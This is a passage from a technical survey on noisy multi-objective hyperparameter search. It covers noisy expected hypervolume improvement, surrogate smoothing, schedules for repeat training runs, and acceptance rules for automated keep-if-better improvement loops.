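EHVI is also computed relative to a frontier, and the observed one may contain lucky scores. In the four-model table from the opening section, B has an expected error rate of 6% and costs 20 cents, while D has 4% and costs 40 cents. An untried configuration, E, with an expected error rate of 5% and a cost of 20 cents would truly dominate B and add (6 − 5) × (40 − 20) = 20 to the hypervolume. But if B's measured error rate were 4.5%, B would appear to dominate E. The calculated improvement would then be zero, giving no reason to train E.

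A score that looks good by chance can also mislead the search. In *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy ran EHVI on a two-objective problem with noise of 5% of each objective's range. EHVI used its evaluation budget trying to improve on scores that only looked optimal, and the solutions it found were clustered in parts of the true frontier. They were still clustered when EHVI used the surrogate's predictions instead of the measured scores.

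#### Averaging over possible frontiers

Their alternative, noisy expected hypervolume improvement (NEHVI), treats the current frontier as unknown. With *N* random draws, it is approximately

NEHVI(x) ≈ (1/N) Σₜ HVI(f̃ₜ(x) | Pₜ)

The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw a plausible set of true scores from the surrogate for the candidate and all the measured configurations together. If a draw makes B worse than it measured, it will usually make configurations similar to B worse too.
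2. Find the frontier Pₜ of the measured configurations in that draw, and calculate how much hypervolume the candidate would add to it.
3. Repeat this *N* times (128 in the experiments) and average the results.

For example, if we treat E's scores as known and B's true error rate is equally likely to be 4.5%, 5.5% or 6.5%, E would add 0, 10 or 30, for an average of 13.3. Using only B's average of 5.5% would give 10. The average over frontiers is higher because an improvement can be large but never negative.

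NEHVI is the best possible rule for choosing one last configuration to train if the aim is to maximize hypervolume and the surrogate is right. It does not account for runs after the next one. It also assigns no value to training B again, because in every draw the repeat has the same expected score as B and adds nothing to the frontier. A repeat could show that B's score was lucky, but NEHVI does not include that benefit, so a developer who wants repeats needs another rule to schedule them.

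#### What the experiments found

Daulton and colleagues compared NEHVI with about ten other methods, usually over 100 repetitions. They judged each method by the noise-free hypervolume of the configurations it had tried. The four main problems were two artificial functions, a video-streaming controller and a car frame, all with added noise of 1% to 10% of each objective's range. If error rates in a search ranged from 4% to 40%, noise of 5% of that range would be 1.8 percentage points.

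NEHVI and a faster, single-draw version of it did best on all four. EHVI with predicted scores was a close second when the methods chose one configuration at a time, which suggests that smoothing itself provides much of the benefit. In a separate test with noise of up to 30% of the range, NEHVI was best at the highest noise levels. Another method won on only one problem, a car design with four objectives and 1% noise, where ordinary EHVI did best.

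In one additional problem, each method tuned eight hyperparameters of a small neural network for classifying images to reduce error and response time, with a new random validation split for every run. NEHVI was again among the best, but the "true" scores were averages of only three runs.

This scoring method gives a search credit for trying a good configuration even if the developer cannot tell which one it was. The team therefore scored the searches a second time, counting only the configurations that each surrogate predicted to be on the frontier. NEHVI still did best, while some methods that ignore noise got worse as runs accumulated, perhaps because outlying scores made the surrogate fit poorly.

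The results disagree with Horn and colleagues, who suggested in 2017 that ignoring the noise works best. Koch and colleagues had left open whether re-interpolation helps. One reason to treat the results with caution is that Daulton and colleagues gave the surrogates the true noise level on every problem except video streaming, while a developer has to estimate it.

Choosing a configuration takes little time compared with training it. On a graphics processor, it took 5 to 8 seconds for most two-objective problems, 21 seconds for the three-objective one and 83 seconds for the four-objective one. NEHVI can also choose a batch to train in parallel by adding one configuration at a time, and the resulting batch has at least 63% of the value of the best possible one. Choosing a batch of 32 took two to four minutes on most two-objective problems, but 41 minutes with four objectives.

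### Tuning language-model systems

*COM-BOM* (Luo and Deshwal, 2025) uses NEHVI to choose which worked examples to put in a language model's prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. The objectives are accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Luo and Deshwal ask the model each validation question several times, take the most common answer and use its share of the answers as the confidence.

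A set of examples has no natural position on a scale, so Luo and Deshwal compare sets by membership. Each example that is in only one of two sets makes them less similar, by an amount the surrogate learns. On tasks from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the method used few calls to the model and matched or beat the alternatives on the two objectives combined. Both objectives come from the same sampled answers, so their noise is probably correlated, but the method models them with two independent surrogates. NEHVI would also allow a joint surrogate, which could account for that correlation.

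*Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025) tunes systems that retrieve documents before answering, adjusting settings such as the choice of language model, the temperature and the size of the text chunks. It uses logarithmic versions of both EHVI and NEHVI, and recommends NEHVI, which accounts for noise, because language models give varying answers. Response time tends to rise with chunk size, and a surrogate can learn such a pattern from a few runs.

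Some newer search methods do not allow for noise. *MOBO-OSD* (2025), which spreads its candidates evenly along the frontier, assumes exact scores and describes this assumption as common in the field. *RaMMOBO* (2026) raises a different concern, that some acquisition functions give no credit for improving one objective without worsening the others. Hypervolume improvement gives credit for such an improvement whenever the candidate enlarges the hypervolume.

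### Predictions compared with single runs

Smoothing works if the surrogate's prediction is closer to a configuration's expected score than the score from one real run is. Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* on published collections of training runs, which researchers use to compare search methods without training any models.

The first collection, NAS-Bench-101, covers 423,000 image-classification architectures, each trained with three seeds. The team left out architectures with a failed run and trained a graph neural network to predict an architecture's accuracy on one seed from its layout. They then compared both the network's predictions and the recorded accuracies from that seed with the average of the other two seeds. In a second test, they used 500 architectures from DARTS, a much larger space, with four other seeds as the reference.

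| Estimate | Average error, NAS-Bench-101 | Average error, DARTS |
|---|---|---|
| Single recorded run | 0.45 points | 0.138 points |
| Graph neural network | 0.34 points | 0.113 points |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | not tested | 0.133 points |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | not tested | 0.151 points |

The reference averages are noisy too, so even a perfect prediction would have differed from them by about 0.26 points on NAS-Bench-101, if the noise is normally distributed and equal for all architectures. Under the same assumptions, the graph network was about as accurate as an average of 2.7 runs on NAS-Bench-101 and 1.7 runs on DARTS. XGBoost was less accurate than a single run, so smoothing with an unsuitable model can add more error than it removes.

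The graph network had to train on more than about 21,500 architectures before it beat the single runs on NAS-Bench-101. In a third space, XGBoost needed about 4,000 architectures, a fifth of its training data. A developer with a hundred runs cannot assume the same benefit, although a search over a few numerical settings may need far less data than one over whole architectures. Zela and colleagues note that with enough repeat runs per architecture, a table of average scores becomes competitive again.

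The surrogates' accuracy also varied within a search space. A surrogate trained only on randomly chosen architectures was less accurate for the best ones, where a developer looking for the frontier most needs accuracy.

Yan, White and colleagues (2021) extended such benchmarks with a model of the noise and full learning curves, which researchers need to test methods that stop runs early. In *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025) built a surrogate benchmark for merging language models, which combines the weights or layers of existing models without further training. They fitted LightGBM to 133,404 evaluations of weight merging and 40,913 of layer stacking, and it explained 92 to 96% of the variance in new scores. They did not test whether it predicts expected scores better than a single evaluation does.

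When search algorithms ran on the layer-stacking surrogate, it tended to overestimate accuracy. The winner's curse may be part of the reason.

### When smoothing fails

#### Wrong noise levels

If the assumed noise is too low, the surrogate follows lucky scores. *Bgolearn* (2026), a toolkit for materials research, sets the noise, when it is unknown, to a tenth of the average standard deviation of the scores. The six scores in the learning-rate example have a standard deviation of 0.86 points, so this rule would set the noise to 0.09 points instead of 1. The surrogate would then predict 5.15% for setting 2 and 5.5% for setting 9, and the lucky configuration would rank first again. The rule may suit precise laboratory measurements, but training runs can be much noisier.

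If the assumed noise is too high, the surrogate smooths out real differences. Assuming 3 points of noise instead of 1 would give predictions of 6.05% and 5.9% for settings 2 and 9, which are nearly the same.

#### Too few runs

Software usually estimates the noise from the same scores that it smooths, by finding the noise level and curve roughness that make those scores most likely. Ghasemzadeh and van Beek show that with few noisy runs, many combinations of the two fit almost equally well. Errors of 7%, 5% and 7% at neighbouring settings could come from a flat curve with noisy measurements or from a real dip. If each configuration has only one run and no two configurations are similar, the fit depends only on the sum of the true variance and the noise variance, so the data cannot separate them. Repeat runs of a configuration help because they share the same expected score, so differences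 between them come from noise.

Ghasemzadeh and van Beek's remedy starts from a prior estimate of the noise and lets the data adjust it. A developer can use the σ from earlier repeat runs as that estimate. On two test functions with two settings each and 5% noise, their surrogate improved clearly between 5 and 20 runs and little between 20 and 30. They describe data as sparse below ten runs per setting, so the threshold for eight hyperparameters would be 80 runs.

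Their full method also directs the search toward regions likely to contain frontier configurations. It did better than ordinary EHVI, but fluctuated strongly at 20% noise. They measured progress by how much further improvement the surrogate predicted, which can be small because the surrogate is wrong.

#### Abrupt changes

Smoothing assumes that similar settings give similar results, but a slightly higher learning rate can make training collapse. If setting 10 in the example had failed with a 40% error, the prediction for setting 9 would rise from 5.6% to about 13%. One failed setting nearby could therefore steer the search away from the best region.

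The developer can leave failed runs out of the fit, as Zela and colleagues did, and record separately where failures occur. Transforming the scores also helps. Daulton and colleagues fitted their image-classifier surrogate to the logit of the error rate, log(p/(1 − p)). This reduces the gap between 5.5% and 40% from about 35 times the gap between 5% and 6% to about 13 times.

Categorical settings, such as the type of optimizer, can also cause jumps. Karl and colleagues note that Gaussian processes have trouble with a mix of numerical and categorical settings, and that developers often use random forests instead. Random forests average many decision trees, which can represent sudden changes.

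#### Shared luck

As with a fixed validation split, one set of test items can inflate the scores of a group of similar configurations. Because those scores agree, the surrogate then predicts high performance across that region. More runs in the region will not correct the error unless the developer scores them on new items.

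## Deciding which configurations to train again during a search

Each run in a search can either try a new configuration or train an old one again. A new configuration may beat everything found so far, while retraining helps show whether a configuration that looks good really is. The right balance depends largely on how big the noise is compared with the real differences between configurations.

A calculation for one objective shows why. Suppose a developer draws *K* random configurations whose expected scores have a standard deviation of σ_μ, trains each *n* times with noise σ, and picks the one with the best average. If scores and noise are normally distributed, the shrinkage formula from the section on the winner's curse implies that the winner's expected score beats that of an average configuration by

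κ_K · σ_μ² / √(σ_μ² + σ²/n)

on average. With a fixed budget, more repeats per configuration (a higher *n*) mean fewer configurations (a lower *K*). The next table gives the winner's real lead, in points, for 100 runs and noise of 1 point.

| Standard deviation of expected scores | 100 configurations once | 50 configurations twice | 20 configurations five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
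| 1 point | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 points | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A search often starts with configurations that differ widely, and trying more of them is then more useful than repeating runs. As the search concentrates on good configurations, they tend to become nearly equal, which makes repeats more useful.

Equal repeats also waste runs on clearly poor configurations, just as they do with a fixed list of models.

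### Four ways to schedule repeats

In 2017, Horn, Dagge and colleagues, in *First Investigations on Noisy Model-Based Multi-Objective Optimization*, compared four strategies:

- Measure once. The search trains every configuration a single time and treats the score as exact.
- Repeat everything. The search trains every configuration the same number of times and uses the average.
- Rolling tide. The search trains each new configuration once, then repeats a few members of the observed frontier before it proposes another.
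- Final repeats. The search measures everything once, then repeats only the members of the final observed frontier.

Repeating training at the end of a search corrects the scores of lucky configurations, but only after those scores have influenced the whole search. It also misses good configurations that unlucky scores kept off the frontier.

The rolling tide strategy comes from an evolutionary algorithm that Fieldsend and Everson, in *The Rolling Tide Evolutionary Algorithm*, designed for noisy objectives. It works as follows:

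1. Measure a set of random configurations once each and find the observed frontier. Keep all the other configurations in an archive.
2. Combine and alter members of the frontier to create a new configuration, and measure it once. Add it to the frontier if no member dominates it.
3. Find the frontier member with the fewest measurements, measure it again and update its average. Do this *k* times.
4. After each new measurement, move configurations between the frontier and the archive according to their current averages.
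5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Near the end of the budget, stop creating configurations and only repeat frontier members.

The archive makes it possible to reverse a false exclusion. In the opening section's example, the measured error rates were 7.0% for A, 7.2% for B, 6.2% for C and 3.6% for D, so A appeared to dominate B and the observed frontier was A, C and D. Suppose a second measurement of C gives 8.4%. C's average rises to 7.3%, and it leaves the frontier because A is now better on both objectives. If a second measurement of A then gives 8.6%, A's average rises to 7.8% and it no longer appears to dominate B. B returns to the frontier without a new run, and the observed frontier now matches the true one.

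Checking the whole archive after every measurement would be slow in a long search, so the algorithm records, for each archived configuration, one configuration that dominates it. It checks the archived configuration again only after remeasuring that dominating configuration, which in practice means three or four checks per repeat.

Rolling tide needs no estimate of the noise. It relies only on averages approaching the expected scores as measurements accumulate, so it can also handle noise that varies between configurations or changes during the search. Fieldsend and Everson tested it on 70 versions of ten standard problems, some with this kind of noise, and found it competitive with four other methods designed for noise. But each run used up to 300,000 measurements, far too many when each measurement requires training a model.

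#### How often to repeat frontier members

With *k* = 1, rolling tide divides its budget about equally between new configurations and repeats. This is not always the best split, so *Elite Accumulative Sampling Strategies for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Fieldsend, 2015) compares a fixed rate of repeats with three rules that adjust it. One gradually raises the average number of measurements per frontier member. The other two adjust the rate based on whether the frontier gets worse.

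If the search keeps all its configurations, the observed frontier gets worse only when a repeat shows that an earlier score was too good. The two rules therefore compare the current frontier with an earlier one at regular intervals. If the frontier has become worse, one rule increases the number of repeats after each new configuration, and the other increases the minimum number of measurements required of every frontier member.

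When noise was low, retraining configurations at a low fixed rate was usually enough. At higher noise levels, raising the minimum number of training runs for each configuration on the frontier tended to work better. A minimum also adapts to changes in the frontier. If many new configurations have just joined, the search retrains those first, and if the membership is stable, it can use more of its runs to try new configurations.

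### Rules based on rank, time or uncertainty

Other rules set a maximum number of measurements, *N*, and give each candidate some fraction of it. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* describes several of them.

A rank-based rule first sorts the candidates into layers. The observed frontier has rank 1, the candidates that would form the frontier without it have rank 2, and so on up to the worst rank, *R*. A candidate of rank *r* gets the fraction

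1 − (r − 1)/(R − 1)

With at most ten measurements per candidate and five ranks, frontier members get ten measurements, candidates of rank 3 get five, and those of rank 5 get only their initial one. A related rule gives more measurements to candidates that dominate many others. Under this rule, a candidate at the end of the frontier, such as a model that uses very few resources, may get too few measurements because it dominates almost no others.

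A time-based rule raises the limit on measurements per candidate in proportion to the fraction of the search that has passed. If the maximum is ten, each candidate can have up to two measurements after 20 of 100 rounds. This fits the pattern in the table above, where repeats become more useful as the remaining candidates become more alike, but the rule also repeats measurements of clearly bad candidates late in the search.

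A standard-error rule trains each candidate repeatedly until the standard error of its average score falls to a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 points, a configuration whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point needs four runs, and one with a standard deviation of 2 points needs 16. The rule adapts to uneven noise, but it also repeats candidates that have no chance of reaching the frontier.

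Syberfeldt, Ng and colleagues (2010) instead base the number of repeats on the comparison the search has to make. Their method, described in *Evolutionary Optimisation of Multi-objective Problems using Confidence-based Dynamic Re-Sampling*, repeats measurements until the probability of selecting the right candidate reaches a chosen confidence level. Candidates that differ clearly need few repeats, and noisy parts of the search space get more repeats than quiet ones.

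A rule of this kind can use many measurements to separate candidates that are nearly tied. Suppose the noise is 1 point and the rule stops when one candidate leads by 1.645 standard errors, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true gap is 2 points, two measurements of each candidate are typically enough. If it is 0.25 points, the rule needs about 87 of each, although choosing the wrong candidate would lower the true score by only a quarter of a point. According to Fieldsend and Everson, the user sets a maximum number of repeats in the method by Syberfeldt and colleagues, which limits this waste.

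The number of repeats can also depend on how much they improve the search. Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, do this for CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that Metoyer used, with one objective and equal, normally distributed noise. They show that if the search measures each candidate *M* times, the expected improvement in one round is at least proportional to

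b − a/M

where *b* reflects the improvement that exact scores would allow and *a* grows with the noise variance. More repeats increase the improvement but cost more, so they maximize the improvement per measurement, (b − a/M)/M. The best number is M = 2a/b. Substituting this into the formula for the improvement gives b/2, so by this bound the search should accept enough noise to lose half of the improvement it could make with exact scores. As the search approaches the best configuration, *b* shrinks and the number of repeats rises.

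In experiments on artificial functions, the method was more likely to get close to the best score than other ways of handling noise in CMA-ES. It gives every candidate in a round the same number of repeats, so it helps decide when to repeat evaluations but not which configurations to repeat.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Horn and colleagues tested their four strategies with SMS-EGO, a surrogate-based search that trains the configuration predicted to add the most hypervolume. They used three searches without a surrogate as baselines. Two chose configurations at random, one measuring each configuration once and the other five times, and the third was the original rolling tide algorithm.

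The first experiment used ten artificial functions with five settings each and added normally distributed noise that was equally strong everywhere. The noise level was 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and the functions' true frontiers run from 0 to 1 on each objective. Each search had 840 measurements. The second experiment tuned three hyperparameters of support vector machines, a type of classifier, on eight datasets to reduce the false-positive and false-negative rates. Each search had 504 measurements, a number set by the same formula as in the first experiment.

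The strategies divided these budgets very differently:

| Strategy | Configurations tried, artificial functions | Rank | Configurations tried, classifiers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, measure once | 840 | 1 | 504 | 6 |
| Surrogate, final repeats | slightly fewer than 840 | 2 | slightly fewer than 504 | 5 |
| Surrogate, rolling tide | 200 | 3 | 120 | 1 |
| Surrogate, repeat everything | 168 | 4 | about 100 | 2 |
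| Original rolling tide | 200 | 5 | 120 | 3 |
| Random search, measure once | 840 | 6 | 504 | 7 |
| Random search, repeat everything | 168 | 7 | about 100 | 4 |

The ranks are based on hypervolume. For the artificial functions, Horn and colleagues recalculated the scores without noise, and for the classifiers they used the half of the data not used in the search. Some neighbouring ranks, such as the bottom two for the classifiers, were too close to separate.

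#### Artificial functions

On the artificial functions, measuring once was best at noise levels of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. At a noise level of 1, the noise was often larger than the range of the frontier, and no strategy was clearly better on most functions.

Searches that measured each configuration once found good configurations but overestimated their scores. With final repeats, the measured frontier was much closer to its members' true scores, and hypervolume was only slightly lower.

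Horn and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without more measurements, by adding a small nugget to the surrogate and reporting its predictions. At a noise level of 0.1, the predictions were closer to the truth than the measured scores on most functions, but repeating the measurements at the end was usually more accurate than either. Larger nuggets made the search worse.

#### Support vector machines

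For the classifiers, each measurement involved training on most of the tuning data and scoring the result on a random tenth, about 230 to 750 items depending on the dataset. Each repeat used a new random split. Rolling tide was best, and repeating everything came second. Measuring each configuration once did worse than a random search that measured each one five times, so using a surrogate did not make up for the lack of repeats.

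Repeating configurations only at the end of the search worked slightly better than measuring each one once, but it still ranked below every strategy that repeated configurations throughout. By the end, the frontier may no longer have contained the configurations most worth repeating.

#### Why the results differ

Horn and colleagues suggest that uneven noise is the reason. When noise is equally strong everywhere, a surrogate can average out errors across neighbouring configurations, so training a new configuration is nearly as informative as repeating one. When some configurations are much noisier than others, this averaging may not work, and repeats become more useful. Horn and colleagues present this as an intuition, and neither experiment tested it.

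One reason for doubt is that the surrogates in the main experiments had a nugget of only 10⁻⁸, so they did almost no smoothing and their predictions passed almost exactly through the measured scores. The two experiments also differed in the number of hyperparameters, the shape of the noise and probably the noise's size relative to the differences between configurations. The table at the start of this section shows that this relative size alone can change which strategy is best.

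A direct test would run all the strategies on the same functions with the same average noise, spread evenly in one condition and unevenly in the other. It should also include a surrogate that models the noise. Until someone runs this test, the experiments by Horn and colleagues support ignoring noise only in searches that resemble their artificial functions. In their classifier experiment, which is closer to what most developers do, ignoring noise was among the worst choices.

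### Repeating only the undecided candidates

Horn later helped develop a method that tries to repeat only candidates whose status is uncertain. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap* uses the probability of dominance described in the section on testing. For each candidate, it estimates the probability that the candidate's average dominates that of each member of the observed frontier, and takes the highest of these probabilities, *P*. It then applies two thresholds:

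- If *P* is below the lower threshold, the candidate has too little chance of improving the frontier, so the search does not repeat it.
- If *P* is above the upper threshold, the candidate is already good enough with high confidence, so the search does not repeat it either.
- If *P* lies between the thresholds, the search measures the candidate again.

The simulations used lower thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 and upper thresholds of 0.75 to 1.

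When a candidate has only one measurement, the method assumes that it is as noisy as the others and uses the 100 most recent deviations of their measurements from their averages. To get the first 100 deviations, it measures more than 100 candidates at the start and repeats the best 100. This takes over 200 measurements before the search begins, which rules out the published version for most developers who must train a model for each measurement.

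The decision rule can also miss a good candidate that should join the frontier without replacing any configuration already there. Suppose the observed frontier contains only A, with a measured error of 7.0% at 10 cents, and D, with 3.6% at 40 cents. B has a measured error of 7.2% at 20 cents, although its expected error is 6%. B cannot dominate A because A is cheaper, and with 500 test items the estimated probability that B dominates D is below 1%. The rule therefore doesn't repeat B, even though B belongs on the true frontier. The paper's introduction describes a different criterion, the probability that the frontier does not dominate the candidate. This probability is about 45% for B, so B would be measured again under that criterion.

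#### Results with symmetric and skewed noise

The simulations added the method to NSGA-II and compared it with NSGA-II using the same number of measurements for every candidate (1, 5, 10 or 20), with NSGA-II using the rules based on rank, time, dominance or standard error, and with rolling tide. Each method's parameters were chosen in a trial of 5,000 measurements, and the comparison used 50,000. The next table gives the share of comparisons in which each method had the highest hypervolume.

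| Method | Normal noise | Skewed noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap rule | 28% | 33% | 36% |
| Same number for every candidate | 14% | 45% | 35% |
| Rank, time, dominance or standard error | 27% | 5% | 6% |
| Rolling tide | 31% | 17% | 24% |

Skewed noise could make a score much worse than its expected value, but better by at most 0.7 or 1 standard deviation, depending on the version. Under this noise, evaluating each candidate only once worked best in most cases. Because no score could be extremely lucky, and half of all scores were at least 0.4 standard deviations too good in the more skewed version, a better candidate was likely to get a similar boost and replace a lucky one. With normal noise, an occasional score is so lucky that even a better candidate is unlikely to match it.

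In significance tests across all simulated settings, the bootstrap rule beat rolling tide in 65% of cases and lost in 25%. Against measuring every candidate equally often, it won in 21% and lost in 22%. These totals depend on the mix of settings, which included about twice as many with skewed noise as with normal noise. The rule's main advantage is that it performed reasonably well under every type of noise, which helps a developer who does not know which type is present.

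The simulations used only noise that was equally strong for all candidates, so they do not test the explanation that Horn and colleagues gave for their earlier results. The simulation results also seem to conflict with those for the artificial functions in that study, where measuring each candidate once did best under normal noise. This could be because the earlier search used a surrogate, or because it made only 840 measurements, while NSGA-II made 50,000 and so had many more chances to produce an extreme score.

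Real training noise can be skewed in the same direction. If most runs of a configuration reach about the same accuracy and a few collapse, lucky scores are not a big problem, but one unlucky run can make the search discard a good configuration. A developer who sees this pattern should reserve repeat runs for configurations that failed while similar ones succeeded.

### What the theory explains

The runtime analyses from the section on false dominance reached a similar conclusion, that measuring once can be safer than replacing a candidate's score in every round. Antipov and Doerr prove it by following how a search recovers from a wrong score. Their algorithm keeps one string of *n* bits and scores it by the number of ones before the first zero. In the simplest version, each step changes one random bit, and with probability *q* the noise flips one random bit before the measurement. The argument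 has four steps:

1. If the stored score is correct, the chance that the next step makes it wrong is at most 2q/n.
2. If the stored score is wrong, each step has a chance of at least (1 − q)/n of correcting it, because the search only has to change one particular bit and then measure without noise. Recovery therefore takes at most n/(1 − q) steps on average.
3. The average time from one correct score to the next is at most 1 + (2q/n) · n/(1 − q) = (1 + q)/(1 − q) steps.
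4. Each time the score is correct, the search has a chance of at least (1 − q)/n of making real progress, and it needs to do so at most *n* times.

Multiplying these gives a running time of at most about (1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² steps. If half of all measurements contain noise, the bound is 6n², compared with n² without noise. The search slows down by a constant factor, however long the string is.

When the search instead measures its current string again at every step, it can make a new kind of mistake. An unlucky measurement can make a good string look bad, so the search accepts a worse one. This happens often near the optimum because almost every change there makes the string worse.

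Antipov and Doerr also ran both versions 128 times on strings of up to 512 bits. When the noise flipped an average of one bit per measurement, the version that measured once found the optimal string within the time limit in all but one run. At 512 bits, the version that repeated measurements did much worse, and its best string scored less than a tenth of the maximum on average. Even when the noise flipped only one bit in every 512 measurements, that version never found the optimal 512-bit string in time and reached 59% of the maximum score.

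Dinot and colleagues attribute the success of measuring each string only once in problems with several objectives partly to diversity. Their algorithm tries to keep one string for each possible score, so it can usually recreate a lost string by changing one bit of a neighbour. A tuning search that keeps good configurations all along the frontier may benefit similarly, but only if small changes to the settings have small effects.

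Dinot and colleagues doubt that their result extends to noise added directly to the score, such as normally distributed noise, because the search could then get stuck on a lucky score that no real configuration can match. They expect repeated measurement to work better there. The bootstrap simulations fit this expectation, since giving every candidate the same number of measurements did well when luck was limited and poorly when it was not.

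Neither analysis counts against rolling tide, which averages all of a configuration's scores instead of keeping only the latest.

### Dividing a budget of 100 runs

Suppose a developer can afford 100 training runs to reduce a classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. The developer expects noise of roughly 1 point but has not measured it. One reasonable plan is:

| Stage | Runs | Use |
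|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | Train ten varied configurations twice each |
| Search | 50 | Train 40 new configurations once, and after every four, repeat the frontier member with the fewest runs |
| Finish | 30 | Train six finalists five more times each |

This plan tries 50 configurations. The ten pairs at the start give an estimate of σ with ten degrees of freedom, so the true value is probably between 0.7 and 1.75 times the estimate. The developer can use this estimate in the surrogate model that proposes new configurations. If σ is already known from similar runs, the developer can use most of the ten early repeats to try new configurations instead.

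The calculation at the start of this section partly supports repeating finalists. Suppose a developer has one objective and equal noise across configurations, and trains 70 random configurations once, then the best six another five times each, which also takes 100 runs. If the expected scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's real lead is about 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the best equal division in the table. The lead is 0.8 instead of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 4.6 instead of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2 points. Repeating finalists therefore helps at all three levels, though it hardly matters when configurations differ widely.

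The search includes ten repeats because final repeats alone did poorly in the support vector machine experiment. The developer should also keep an archive of dominated configurations, as the rolling tide algorithm does.

The six finalists should include some near misses, which are configurations that would join the observed frontier if their scores improved slightly. If the frontier has four members, near misses can take the other two places. When two finalists are each truly 1 point better on a different objective, the chance of false dominance is 8% after six runs each, compared with 36% after one. If the frontier has ten members, 30 runs are too few to separate them all this well. The developer then has to accept more errors or concentrate on the part of the frontier that matters to the user.

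None of the experiments above tested this plan or a budget this small, so the developer should adjust it as results come in:

| Observation | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Repeats differ far less than configurations do | Use most of the remaining repeats for new configurations |
| Some configurations are much noisier than others | Repeat a frontier member after every new configuration instead of every fourth |
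| The frontier gets worse whenever its members are repeated | Require at least two or three runs before a configuration can stay on the frontier |
| Some runs collapse | Repeat failed configurations whose neighbours did well |
| The developer will deploy the trained weights themselves | Score the models on new items instead of retraining |

With ten pairs of runs, you can detect that noise varies between configurations only if the variation is extreme, because each configuration's noise is estimated from a single difference between two runs. Pooling the pairs by group, such as high and low learning rates, makes large differences in noise easier to detect. If the groups look similar, the repeats made during the search provide another check on the configurations whose noise matters most.

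## Accepting changes in automated improvement loops

AI agents now run some searches on their own. An agent proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if the score improves, and builds the next change on the result. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), for example, an agent trains one model at a time and either commits each change as the new baseline or reverts it.

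In such a loop, each accepted score becomes the score later candidates must beat. If a harmful change is accepted by luck, all later candidates inherit it, which Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, call "champion pollution". If the change is harmless but its score was an overestimate, real improvements may score lower and be rejected, so the incumbent stays in place. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which lets agents rewrite the code around a language model, the loop rejected eight candidates in a row after one unusually high score, all within noise of the incumbent.

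Noise also matters more as a loop goes on, because the available gains shrink. *Rehearse* (2026) examined logs of automated research and found that 70% of changes improved the score in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. Among changes that helped, the average improvement fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

### Retraining a model or rewriting its instructions

Many loops freeze the model's weights and change only its prompt or the code around it, so their scores contain evaluation noise but no training noise.

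A loop that retrains the model has both. By Verma's estimate for reinforcement learning, each decision about a 2-point gain would then take 99 runs of the incumbent and 99 of the candidate.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) trained a model on its own majority-vote answers with three seeds and tested it on the same 175 problems each time. With one seed, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11, a net gain of 9. The other two seeds led to net losses of 10 (19 learned, 29 lost) and 6 (18 learned, 24 lost). A loop that used only the first seed would have accepted this training method.

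When a seed produces a truly better model, the loop keeps that advantage only if the next round continues from the accepted weights instead of training a new model from scratch with the changed recipe.

### A model of the keep-if-better step

Hu and Tang, in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a loop that proposes *K* changes to the incumbent in each round and scores them all on the same items. For change *k*,

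measured gainₖ = true gainₖ + c + ηₖ

In this random-effects model, the true gains are drawn from a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The error *c* is the same for all *K* changes because each is compared with the same incumbent on the same items, while ηₖ is specific to each change. Both errors average zero if the items are new.

Every change is compared with the same incumbent score, so an error in that score cannot affect which change looks best. But if the score is unluckily low, every change can look like an improvement.

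If the shared error is negligible, the rule that maximizes the expected gain of one round accepts the best change when its measured gain exceeds

−m · e²/s²

where *e* is the standard deviation of the noise in a measured gain. Suppose changes lower accuracy by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points. If the noise is 8 points with 16 test items, it is 2 points with 256. The threshold is then 6.5 points with 16 items but only 0.4 with 256. Accepting any positive gain is the best rule only if the average change has no effect.

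In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions, starting from a single sentence, and most changes were harmful. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task.

Harmful proposals make the winner's curse worse. With noise of 8 points, a rewrite that truly lowers accuracy by 8 points still appears to improve it 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain averages about 4 points, about 12 points above the true change.

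### Acceptance rules and their assumptions

Hu and Tang compare five kinds of rule. Each first picks the most promising candidate and then decides whether it should replace the incumbent.

| Rule | Accepts the candidate if | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Its measured gain is positive | The average change neither helps nor harms |
| Significance test | It beats the incumbent in a McNemar test | Nobody used these items to choose the candidate or the incumbent |
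| Anytime-valid test | The evidence for it reaches a limit at any point during testing | The same, but testing can stop at any time |
| Select-then-confirm | It wins on half of the items and beats the incumbent on the other half | The second half did not influence any earlier choice |
| Bayesian threshold | Its expected true gain is positive | The loop knows the distribution of true gains, for example from a pilot run |

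*PACE* (2026) proposes the anytime-valid test, which works like a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a wealth of 1. The wealth rises by half whenever only the candidate gets an item right and falls by half whenever only the incumbent does. If the two versions are equally good, the expected wealth stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The loop can therefore check after every item and accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Getting there takes at least eight items that only the candidate gets right, so a test with 16 items rarely accepts anything.

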